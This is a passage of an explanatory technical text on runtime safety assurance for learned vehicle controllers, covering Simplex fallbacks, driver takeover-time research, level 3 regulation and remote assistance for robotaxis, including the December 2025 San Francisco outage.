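When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the safe controller took over and steadied it. But the decision module tested only the present state and did not predict where the next command would lead. The same shortcut made the example car hit the obstacle at 15 km/h. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and left out the prediction because time was short and their certified region was much smaller than the true one. They never saw the problem in their tests.

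In the second experiment, a small rover drove a 20-metre course through corridors. The safe side used only LiDAR, at ten measurements a second, and limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, then zero as the rover approached an obstacle. The team determined the distances for these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. The rover stopped in time when driven straight at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safe side issued a stop command within its 100-millisecond period.

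The team then simulated an attack through the learned side's internet connection, which doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safe side slowed the rover whenever it came too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The team had set short safety distances at the sides to avoid false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor, and argued that they were sufficient because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The attack removed that limit, which left the safety argument for the side walls incomplete. The successful run is reassuring, but it does not show that these distances are always sufficient at higher speeds.

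Isolation becomes harder to set up as the system grows. The rover's safe side needed two cores, a reduced version of Linux and a robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This is far more software than the pendulum needed, and it is much harder to verify. A hypervisor also cannot protect against a failure of the chip or its power supply, which would stop both controllers.

### When there is no simple safe action

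Stopping a car ends the danger on an empty road, but in traffic it may create a new one. A driver who comes round a bend at 25 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 87.5 m to stop behind the stationary car. Driverless vehicles have stopped in live traffic, as a later section describes. Pulling over is often safer, but the safe controller would need to detect where the lanes are, whether the shoulder is free and what is approaching from behind. The LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex provides too little information for this.

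A drone can hover and an aeroplane can circle to stay safe, but only until they run out of energy. If the state includes the remaining fuel, circling does not keep the aircraft in the recoverable region indefinitely. A complete proof needs a safe controller that can also land the aircraft, which is a much more complex task than flying level.

The insulin pump cannot simply stop, and it cannot take back a dose, which keeps working for hours. Insulin already in the body acts like the car's momentum. A recoverable region based only on the present glucose level would be wrong, because a patient with a normal reading may still have a large dose taking effect. The safe controller has to track recent doses, including those the learned controller gave just before the switch. Even then, it relies on assumptions about food and exercise, which it cannot measure.

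A safe controller for these plants needs much of the same perception and planning that made the learned controller complex. Engineers can sometimes reduce this problem by making the safe controller responsible only for a limited time, until a person or a more capable system takes over, but the guarantee then depends on that takeover happening in time.

### Safe commands that make the task impossible

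A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Suppose the example car has to travel 10 km in 12 minutes. At 15 m/s, the trip takes just over 11 minutes. If a safe controller holds the car to 10 m/s for more than 160 seconds, the car will be late even if it then returns to 15 m/s, although none of the controller's commands put anyone at risk during that time. Such a delay is a nuisance for a delivery but may be dangerous for an ambulance or a drone with a limited battery.

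In June 2026, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested a monitor for such failures in a simple highway simulator. The vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. The researchers inserted faults into the route planner, so the harmful commands came from the planner and not from a safe controller. A faulty command might, for example, skip a checkpoint without bringing the vehicle near a collision. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make driving unsafe or the task impossible. The table gives the results of 108 simulated drives per method.

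| Method | Tasks completed | Impossible tasks detected | Interventions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the task's present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and the task | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex baseline detected none of these faults because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked the present state detected many, but usually too late to save the task. The system completed 52% of tasks when it predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, but predicting further ahead barely increased the completion rate.

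A small test in which a pretrained neural network issued the commands gave a similar result, with the share of tasks completed rising from 28% to 75% over 36 drives per method. The figures are less certain than the number of drives suggests, because the main comparison reused three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. The fallback, which slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, did not maintain even ordinary driving safety in 24 of the monitor's 30 failed drives, often in dense traffic.

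### Controllers built on foundation models

These problems become harder when a car or robot uses foundation models, large general-purpose models that interpret images and language and can generate plans. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for such systems, which grew out of discussions at a seminar. They propose an architecture and list open problems, but report no experiment that tests the architecture as a whole.

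Some researchers do not expect anyone to verify a general-purpose model soon, so they want to limit what it can do. The model would help build a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle, their positions and their relations, but it would not control the vehicle directly. Each entry would include its uncertainty and source, and the perception system would have to report "unknown" outside the conditions in which it works. Conventional software could then check plans against this description.

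A Simplex architecture would enforce the limits while the vehicle runs. It would reject or change a single action for a minor violation, and switch to a verified safe controller if the conditions for trusting the learned controller no longer held. Formal verification would supply the rules for these decisions, and testing would supply the thresholds that proofs cannot, such as how much uncertainty is too much. Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds are evidence and not a guarantee.

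The proposed research agenda starts with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as translating a written requirement into a formal rule. The next step is to combine evidence about the parts into a safety case for the whole vehicle, and direct verification of foundation models comes last. The agenda leaves open how to turn vague requirements such as "keep a safe distance" into exact ones, and how to keep a safety case valid when the model or its surroundings change.

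The most difficult open problem may be the world model. If a pedestrian is missing from it, a plan can pass every check and still lead to a collision. In the agenda, the runtime monitor reads the same world model that the learned controller plans with. Bansal and colleagues' rule says that the safety layer may not depend on an output that also feeds the function it protects, because one fault could then disable both. A vehicle built to this agenda would therefore still need a separate source of obstacle data, such as the LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex.

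## Handing control to a driver or pilot

A driver can do things that a simple safe controller cannot, such as following a police officer's hand signals, judging whether the hard shoulder is clear or reversing out of a blocked road. But the driver needs time to take over and may be reading when the alarm sounds.

The driver's role depends on the level of automation, which the standards body SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no driver under the conditions it was designed for.

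### From the request to stable control

A takeover consists of several steps, which partly overlap:

1. The car detects that it is approaching a situation it cannot handle and issues a takeover request, usually a sound together with a message or a vibration.
2. The driver stops the other task and puts down anything they are holding.
3. They look at the road and the mirrors.
4. They work out what is wrong, what the surrounding traffic is doing and how to respond.
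5. They make the first deliberate input by steering or braking.
6. They complete the manoeuvre and bring the car under stable control.

The driver's attention moves to the road gradually. In the first version of their review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) describe a lag during which the earlier task still competes for attention. If time runs out before the driver understands the situation, they have to respond in a rush.

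Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal by more than 10%. Others end the measurement when the driver's hands touch the wheel. In the 2026 version of their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint reject that earlier end point because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations and reveals little about their understanding. The steering threshold is also imperfect, because a startled driver's 3-degree jerk of the wheel would count as deliberate.

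The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer cope. In most experiments, that is the moment the car would reach an obstacle at its present speed. Liang and colleagues call the part of the budget that remains after the first deliberate input the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The driver needs the buffer to complete the manoeuvre. The example car needs 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, a distance it covers in 1.5 s at constant speed. If the buffer is less than 1.5 s, the car hits a stationary obstacle even if the driver's first input is full braking. If the buffer is negative, the car reaches the obstacle before the driver acts.

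### Measured takeover times

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compiled the largest collection of measurements in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They took 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each mean was for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, and the average of the means was 2.72 s. The example car travels 40.8 m in that time, so it needs 63.3 m to stop, compared with 24.6 m when the decision module switches to the safe controller.

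Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, partly because the tasks were so different. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, with a mean of 0.87 s, they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what changes the takeover time. The table shows the average differences. An asterisk marks results based on five or fewer studies.

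| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
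| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

Drivers with a larger time budget use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time does not simply measure ability. This may also explain why the analysis found no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow with age. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

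Later work confirms that the type of task matters. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks involving the eyes, mind and hands delay drivers more than tasks involving only the eyes and mind. The effects of traffic and urgency are less certain. A later meta-analysis of 51 studies associated heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Experiments usually differ in several ways at once, so analyses that compare them can easily attribute a difference to the wrong cause.

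Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests. The mean for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 s, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 s.

Designing for the test drivers' 1.14 s would be a mistake. Test drivers watch the road as part of their job, know the system's weaknesses and have taken over many times before. In the simulator studies, drivers who had taken over just once before responded a second faster, and those who could anticipate the request responded half a second faster. An owner who has been watching a film for forty minutes and has never experienced a request has neither advantage.

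Even 2.72 s is probably too low for such an owner, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part under several conditions and so could practise. The means also leave out drivers who never responded.

### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so the distribution of takeover times is right-skewed. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12.3% higher than the median. This ratio allows a rough estimate of how slow the slowest drivers are. Suppose that individual times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2.72 s and a median of 2.72/1.123 = 2.42 s. The example car would then need the following distances.

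| Drivers slower than this | Takeover time | Distance before the first input | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.42 s | 36.3 m | 58.8 m |
| 40% | 2.72 s (the mean) | 40.8 m | 63.3 m |
| 5% | 5.35 s | 80.2 m | 102.7 m |
| 1% | 7.43 s | 111.4 m | 133.9 m |
| 0.1% | 10.73 s | 161.0 m | 183.5 m |

If the car issued its request 63.3 m from the obstacle, about 40% of drivers would hit the obstacle. For 99.9% of drivers to avoid it, the car would have to issue the request from almost three times that distance. The last rows are the least reliable, because they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are few measurements. Zhang and colleagues warn that even rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause accidents, and that their analysis is not suitable for deciding which time budget is safe.

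The stopping distances also assume that the driver brakes fully and correctly from the first input. Real drivers often do worse, especially under time pressure. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which short time budgets led to fast responses with dangerously hard braking or steering. The meta-analysis of 51 studies also linked shorter takeover times to stronger acceleration, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver acted before understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low mean takeover time as a design goal, and recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers more time.

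### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 s, but researchers do not agree that this is enough. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 s in a selection of studies tabulated in a review by Liang and colleagues. The studies tested different people and situations. Some measured success by whether drivers avoided a crash, and others by how comfortable the drivers felt.

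Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in these studies from the recommended budgets, which left an average buffer of 6.00 s after an average takeover time of 2.65 s. On these figures, a driver needs more than twice as long for the manoeuvre as for the first response. But making every budget longer has a drawback, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

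An adaptive time budget would give each driver only as much time as they need. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how long such a budget should be by testing 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulator without a motion platform. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a motorway towards the scene of a crash. Seven seconds before it would have reached the scene, the car gave three beeps and a message instructing the driver to take over and change lanes.

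Each participant went through nine takeovers, which combined three traffic densities with three versions of a memory task in which they watched a blue box move around and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. After each takeover they rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked. The simulator recorded how hard they braked and steered and how close they came to a collision.

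Nobody crashed. Heavier traffic worsened all six measures of performance and comfort, while a harder memory task worsened three of them. Most drivers wanted more than 7 s, and the slower they had been to take over, the longer the budget they preferred. Performance was best when the driver had 5 to 6 s left after the first deliberate input. From the drivers' preferences, the team derived a simple rule:

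- If the predicted takeover time is 3 s or less, add a buffer of 6.35 s.
- If it is longer, add a buffer of 5.30 s.

For a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.72 s, the time budget would be 9.07 s, so the example car would have to issue its request 136 m before the obstacle. Around 3 s, the rule oddly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 s would get 9.25 s, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 s would get only 8.40 s.

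The average error between the budgets and the drivers' preferences was 13% lower with this rule than with the fixed 7 s. This is weak evidence for adaptation, because most drivers wanted more than 7 s. The team did not compare the rule with a longer fixed budget, which might have done equally well.

The experiment also did not vary the buffer independently. Every budget was 7 s, so a driver who responded after 1.5 s had a buffer of 5.5 s. The good results with buffers of 5 to 6 s therefore come from drivers who responded within 1 to 2 s, and these drivers may have been more skilled or faced an easier situation. Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer longer than 5 s adds little, but with a 7 s budget they could not test buffers much longer than 6 s. They also cite an earlier experiment that offered buffers from 3 to 6 s, in which drivers preferred 4 s.

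No participant experienced an adaptive budget, which would require the car to predict the takeover time before each request. The car could base its prediction on the traffic, whether the driver's hands are free and data from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. It would also have to detect the problem early enough. Liang and colleagues accept that their method does not suit sudden emergencies, such as another car cutting in, when the system has to act immediately.

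### Pilots who know that something has failed

An autopilot that disconnects when it can no longer control the aircraft may hand over at the worst moment. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* tested whether an earlier warning helps. In the main experiment, 15 people, mostly students and one airline pilot, used a joystick to keep a ball representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle on a laptop screen. An autopilot did this at first, but after 50 s the simulated aircraft began to respond more sluggishly and with a delay of 0.2 s. A sound then signalled the participant to take over.

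The researchers timed one of the warnings by the actuator's reserve, which they define as

reserve = 1 − |command| / largest possible command.

If an elevator can move by 20 degrees and the autopilot commands 15, the reserve is 25%. The warning sounds when the reserve changes about three standard deviations faster than in normal flight. In this experiment, it sounded 1.1 s after the failure. The researchers compared this warning with an immediate one and a late one.

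| Warning after the failure | Reaction to the warning | Tracking error | Rise in error after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 s | 0.99 s | 348 | 26 |
| 5.5 s | 1.07 s | 383 | 216 |
| No takeover | – | 478 | – |

The participants did better than the autopilot alone at every warning time. The overall tracking errors with the first two warnings are too close to tell apart. The last column compares the tracking error in the 10 s after the failure with the error in the 10 s before it, and seems to clearly favour the 1.1 s warning. The high figure for the late warning does not show that the person took over badly, because the failing autopilot was still in control for more than six of the 10 s after the failure. When three participants repeated the test with a milder failure, no warning time had a clear advantage.

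The reaction time of about 1 s is close to the best anyone could expect, because the participants had practised, had no other task and were waiting for the sound. They also did not have to notice or diagnose the failure themselves.

In a second experiment, ten of the participants supervised a simulated F-16 without taking over. The actuators lost most of their effectiveness in two stages, and a sound and a coloured line signalled each failure and its severity. The participants then chose a number from 1 to 20 that set how far the autopilot relaxed its flight targets to keep the actuators away from their limits. The aircraft followed its targets better and kept more actuator capacity in reserve than with any of three autopilots working alone.

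This division of work is promising because the person makes a slow judgement while the autopilot does the fast control, but the result does not show that a person was necessary. Training had taught the participants which settings suited which failures, so a stored table might have worked as well. One of the three autopilots used the same setting but fixed it at 50, far outside the participants' range.

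### Rules for cars that let the driver look away

Drivers cannot take over safely on a second's notice if the car has allowed them to read. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore requires the car to have its own fallback. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The original version of January 2021 limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to *UN R157*, GlobalAutoRegs' list of the regulation's versions.

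The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit on the route, may trigger it, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the demand begins, the car must turn off anything unrelated to driving that the driver is watching on its built-in screens. This helps with the second step of the takeover, but has no effect on a phone in the driver's hand. The car must also operate the wipers, lights and demister as needed to help the driver resume control.

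If the driver does not take over while the demand lasts, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means stopping with as little danger as possible. It may change lanes to reach the hard shoulder or another suitable place, but it may also have to stop in its own lane. A severe failure of the vehicle or of the lane-keeping system can trigger the same manoeuvre.

The regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself, without relying on the driver, when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it. For the example car and a stationary obstacle, this point comes at 22.5 m, the distance the car needs to stop at 5 m/s².

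Higher speeds make it much harder to warn the driver in time. Liang and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 s to respond. To allow those 10 s and then brake at 5 m/s² to a stop before a stationary obstacle, a car would need to detect the obstacle from 194 m away at 60 km/h and from 491 m away at 130 km/h.

Few drivers have used such systems. As of late 2026, neither of the two German manufacturers that pioneered them offers one in its current flagship models. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company left it out of the revised S-Class and EQS because of weak demand and high costs. The company's technical director, Jörg Burzer, says Drive Pilot came too early. Mercedes-Benz is working on a successor for speeds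 up to 130 km/h but has not given a date.

BMW's Personal Pilot worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* reports that BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026 and also gave cost as a reason. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Jacobs describes it in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* as the only certified level 3 system that US drivers could buy.

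Both companies now concentrate on level 2 systems, which work in many more situations but require the driver to watch the road. This avoids the problem of a driver who is reading, but only if drivers keep watching while the car drives.

### What a handover requires

Handing control to a driver requires someone in the driver's seat who is fit to drive. A camera can check whether the driver's eyes are open, but a person can look at the road without taking it in. Czech law has allowed drivers of level 3 cars to read, but not to sleep, since January 2026, according to Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* (2026). If nobody is on board, the takeover request has to go to a remote operator.

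The driver also has to notice the alarm and understand whether they or the car is in control, which is not always obvious. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reporter describes testing a level 2 car whose display changed colour when he could let go of the wheel. He could hardly see the change in bright sunlight, and the steering wheel hid a second indicator. The car also prompted him several times to put his hands back on the wheel when little was happening around it, the kind of false alarm that drivers learn to ignore.

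Even a clear alarm doesn't help if the driver has too little time to respond, so the safe controller has to handle any anomaly that could become dangerous within a few seconds. For slower problems, drivers need practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers rather than inventing new kinds of alarm, since the type of alarm made little difference as long as it was not purely visual. Good automation gives drivers less practice because they take over only occasionally, and conditions are often already difficult when they do. A pilot may also face an aircraft that responds differently after the failure, as the participants in the joystick experiment did.

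Finally, the manual controls have to work. During the Engadget test, the car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle, and the reporter stopped it by grabbing the wheel, which did not resist him. Automation that keeps overriding the pilot takes away this protection, as a later section describes. A takeover also cannot make up for a mechanical fault such as weak brakes.

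## Asking a remote operator for help

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, so it sends requests for help to an operations centre, which may be on another continent. How much the taxi relies on the connection depends on whether the operator advises it or drives it remotely.

### Advice or control

In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle remotely. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks in the United States, set out this distinction in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora's remote staff can only advise, and the company requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

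Remote driving needs a much better link. Suppose someone drives the example car remotely at 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s in each direction. The person sees every hazard 0.25 s late, and the braking command takes another 0.25 s to arrive. With a reaction time of 1 s, about what the practised participants in the joystick experiment achieved, the car needs

15 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) + 22.5 = 45 m

to stop, twice its normal stopping distance. If the link fails, nobody is driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 s can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that gives a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

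If a car is parked at the kerb, a remote operator can think about a blocked lane for ten seconds without adding any danger. A moving car can also wait for advice if it can safely handle whatever happens in the meantime. Remote assistance therefore suits vehicles that can already slow down or stop safely on their own.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter to Markey describes a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls where passengers get in and out:

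1. The vehicle recognises that the situation is ambiguous, comes to a safe stop and requests help. It sends information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can use the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin.
2. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
3. The vehicle checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds it safe. If there is an object in the path, it does not proceed.
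4. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's vehicles also request help in ambiguous situations where they could proceed confidently without it. They keep driving themselves while they wait, and usually resolve the question before an agent answers. The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

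The vehicle makes the final decision in both companies' systems. It checks the remote operator's advice much as the decision module checks a learned controller's command, but no comparable proof supports this check, and it can catch only errors that the vehicle can recognise.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* quotes him as saying, "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles." Waymo answered Senator Markey's questions in writing on 17 February, and Tesla did so on 26 March.

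| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on duty at a time | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Typical one-way delay | 0.15 s from US centres, 0.25 s from abroad | Not disclosed |
| Remote driving | None | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| How often vehicles need help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

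Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary published on the same day as its letter, puts its fleet at 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a US-based agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla allows its staff to take direct control only after every other intervention has failed, and only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less. Direct control lets them move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. The speed limit makes the delay easier to tolerate. Half a second of delay adds about 2.2 m to the stopping distance at 10 mph, compared with 7.5 m at the example car's usual speed.

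### Objections and replies

Markey's first objection is that no company would say how often its vehicles need help, which makes it hard to judge how autonomous they are. Waymo replies that the number of requests means little, because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that the figures would help competitors. The first point is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have avoided the problem. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Its vehicles have evidently got better at passing obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether they need less help overall.

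He also objects to Waymo's overseas agents, who make up about half of its remote staff, because their connection is slower and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex cases to a team in the United States. The extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters when the whole exchange takes several seconds. The objection about licences is stronger, since advice may depend on knowing American traffic rules.

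The companies' main reassurance is that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A vehicle can refuse a path if it detects a cyclist there. But it most needs help with questions it cannot answer itself, and it is much less able to reject wrong answers to those.

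### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Roy (2025), in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, reports that this procedure dated from the service's early days, when the fleet was smaller.

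The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the other cases, about 60 in total. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

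Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, objected that the company had also withheld the number of requests and the response times. The alliance added that stops shorter than two minutes can still cause long traffic jams.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because staff put emergency work ahead of keeping records.

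Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's account supports this view, although the software sent the confirmation requests that staff could not keep up with.

### Why 70 agents were not enough

A simple calculation shows how a staff that is large enough on an ordinary day can fall behind. Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so assume 30 seconds of an agent's time per request. Seventy agents then clear 140 requests a minute. If all 3,000 vehicles sent a request at once, clearing them would take

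3,000 / 140 = 21.4 minutes.

The average vehicle would wait almost 11 minutes. If each request took 10 seconds, the backlog would take 7 minutes to clear, and if each took 60 seconds, it would take 43 minutes. The calculation assumes that every agent can answer every request, but Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request.

In ordinary operation, if each vehicle needed help once an hour, which is also an assumption, the fleet would send 50 requests a minute, just over a third of what the agents can handle. As long as the vehicles run into trouble independently, the standard deviation is about √50, or 7, so almost every minute would bring fewer than 75 requests. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that there were agents to spare.

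During a power outage, requests are no longer independent, because the same cause affects hundreds of vehicles at once. Each vehicle also asks for help repeatedly. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, an answer takes 30 seconds, and each car reaches another dark traffic light three minutes after its last answer. If agents always responded immediately, the cars would send 229 requests a minute, well above the limit of 140. A queue builds up until so many cars are standing still that the others send only 140 requests a minute. At that point 420 cars are driving, 70 are being helped and 310 are waiting. Each car stands at every dark light for 2.7 minutes instead of 30 seconds.

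Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, warns that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make real delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Robotaxis also block one another, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers the oldest request first may be helping a car that another car is still blocking.

Reducing the number of requests is more effective than hiring for the worst case. Answering all 3,000 vehicles within a minute would take 1,500 agents. After the outage, Waymo made it possible to mark a whole area as having no power, so that the cars there need less confirmation. One human decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and, according to SFCTA, a system for prioritizing problems. These changes address the December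 failure well, but an earthquake would raise other questions, such as whether a damaged road is passable.

### The blockages of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, Waymos blocked traffic around a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has published an exact count, but ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded, and KQED reports that more than 30 were stuck in the display's only parking area. Several ran out of battery, and traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them. Clearing the cars took two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency department cited in The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

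Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. It is unclear what part requests for help played in the incidents. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that stood behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. A remote agent might have suggested a way past, since human drivers eventually found one, but advice could not have moved a car with an empty battery.

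The two incidents led to several proposals for new rules. San Francisco asked the state commission to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with local agencies. In late July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, as Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. Markey has announced a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delays and reporting. Limits on transmission delay would have done little in December, when the problem was the wait for a free agent, which San Francisco's proposal comes closer to addressing.

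### What remote help requires

The vehicle needs to wait somewhere safe, not in the middle of an intersection. If possible, it should leave the flow of traffic before it needs an answer. Markey's report notes that the companies assume in their plans that a vehicle can pull over without advice, which may not be true on a blocked street. Waiting also uses energy, so the vehicle needs enough charge to drive away afterwards.

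Remote help also needs a working link, which the event that causes the requests may damage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's four centres can take over one another's work, but a car that has lost its signal has to reach a safe place on its own.

Like a driver who takes over, a remote agent needs time to understand the scene, but the agent has only the vehicle's data to go by. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Agents may also tire over long shifts. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

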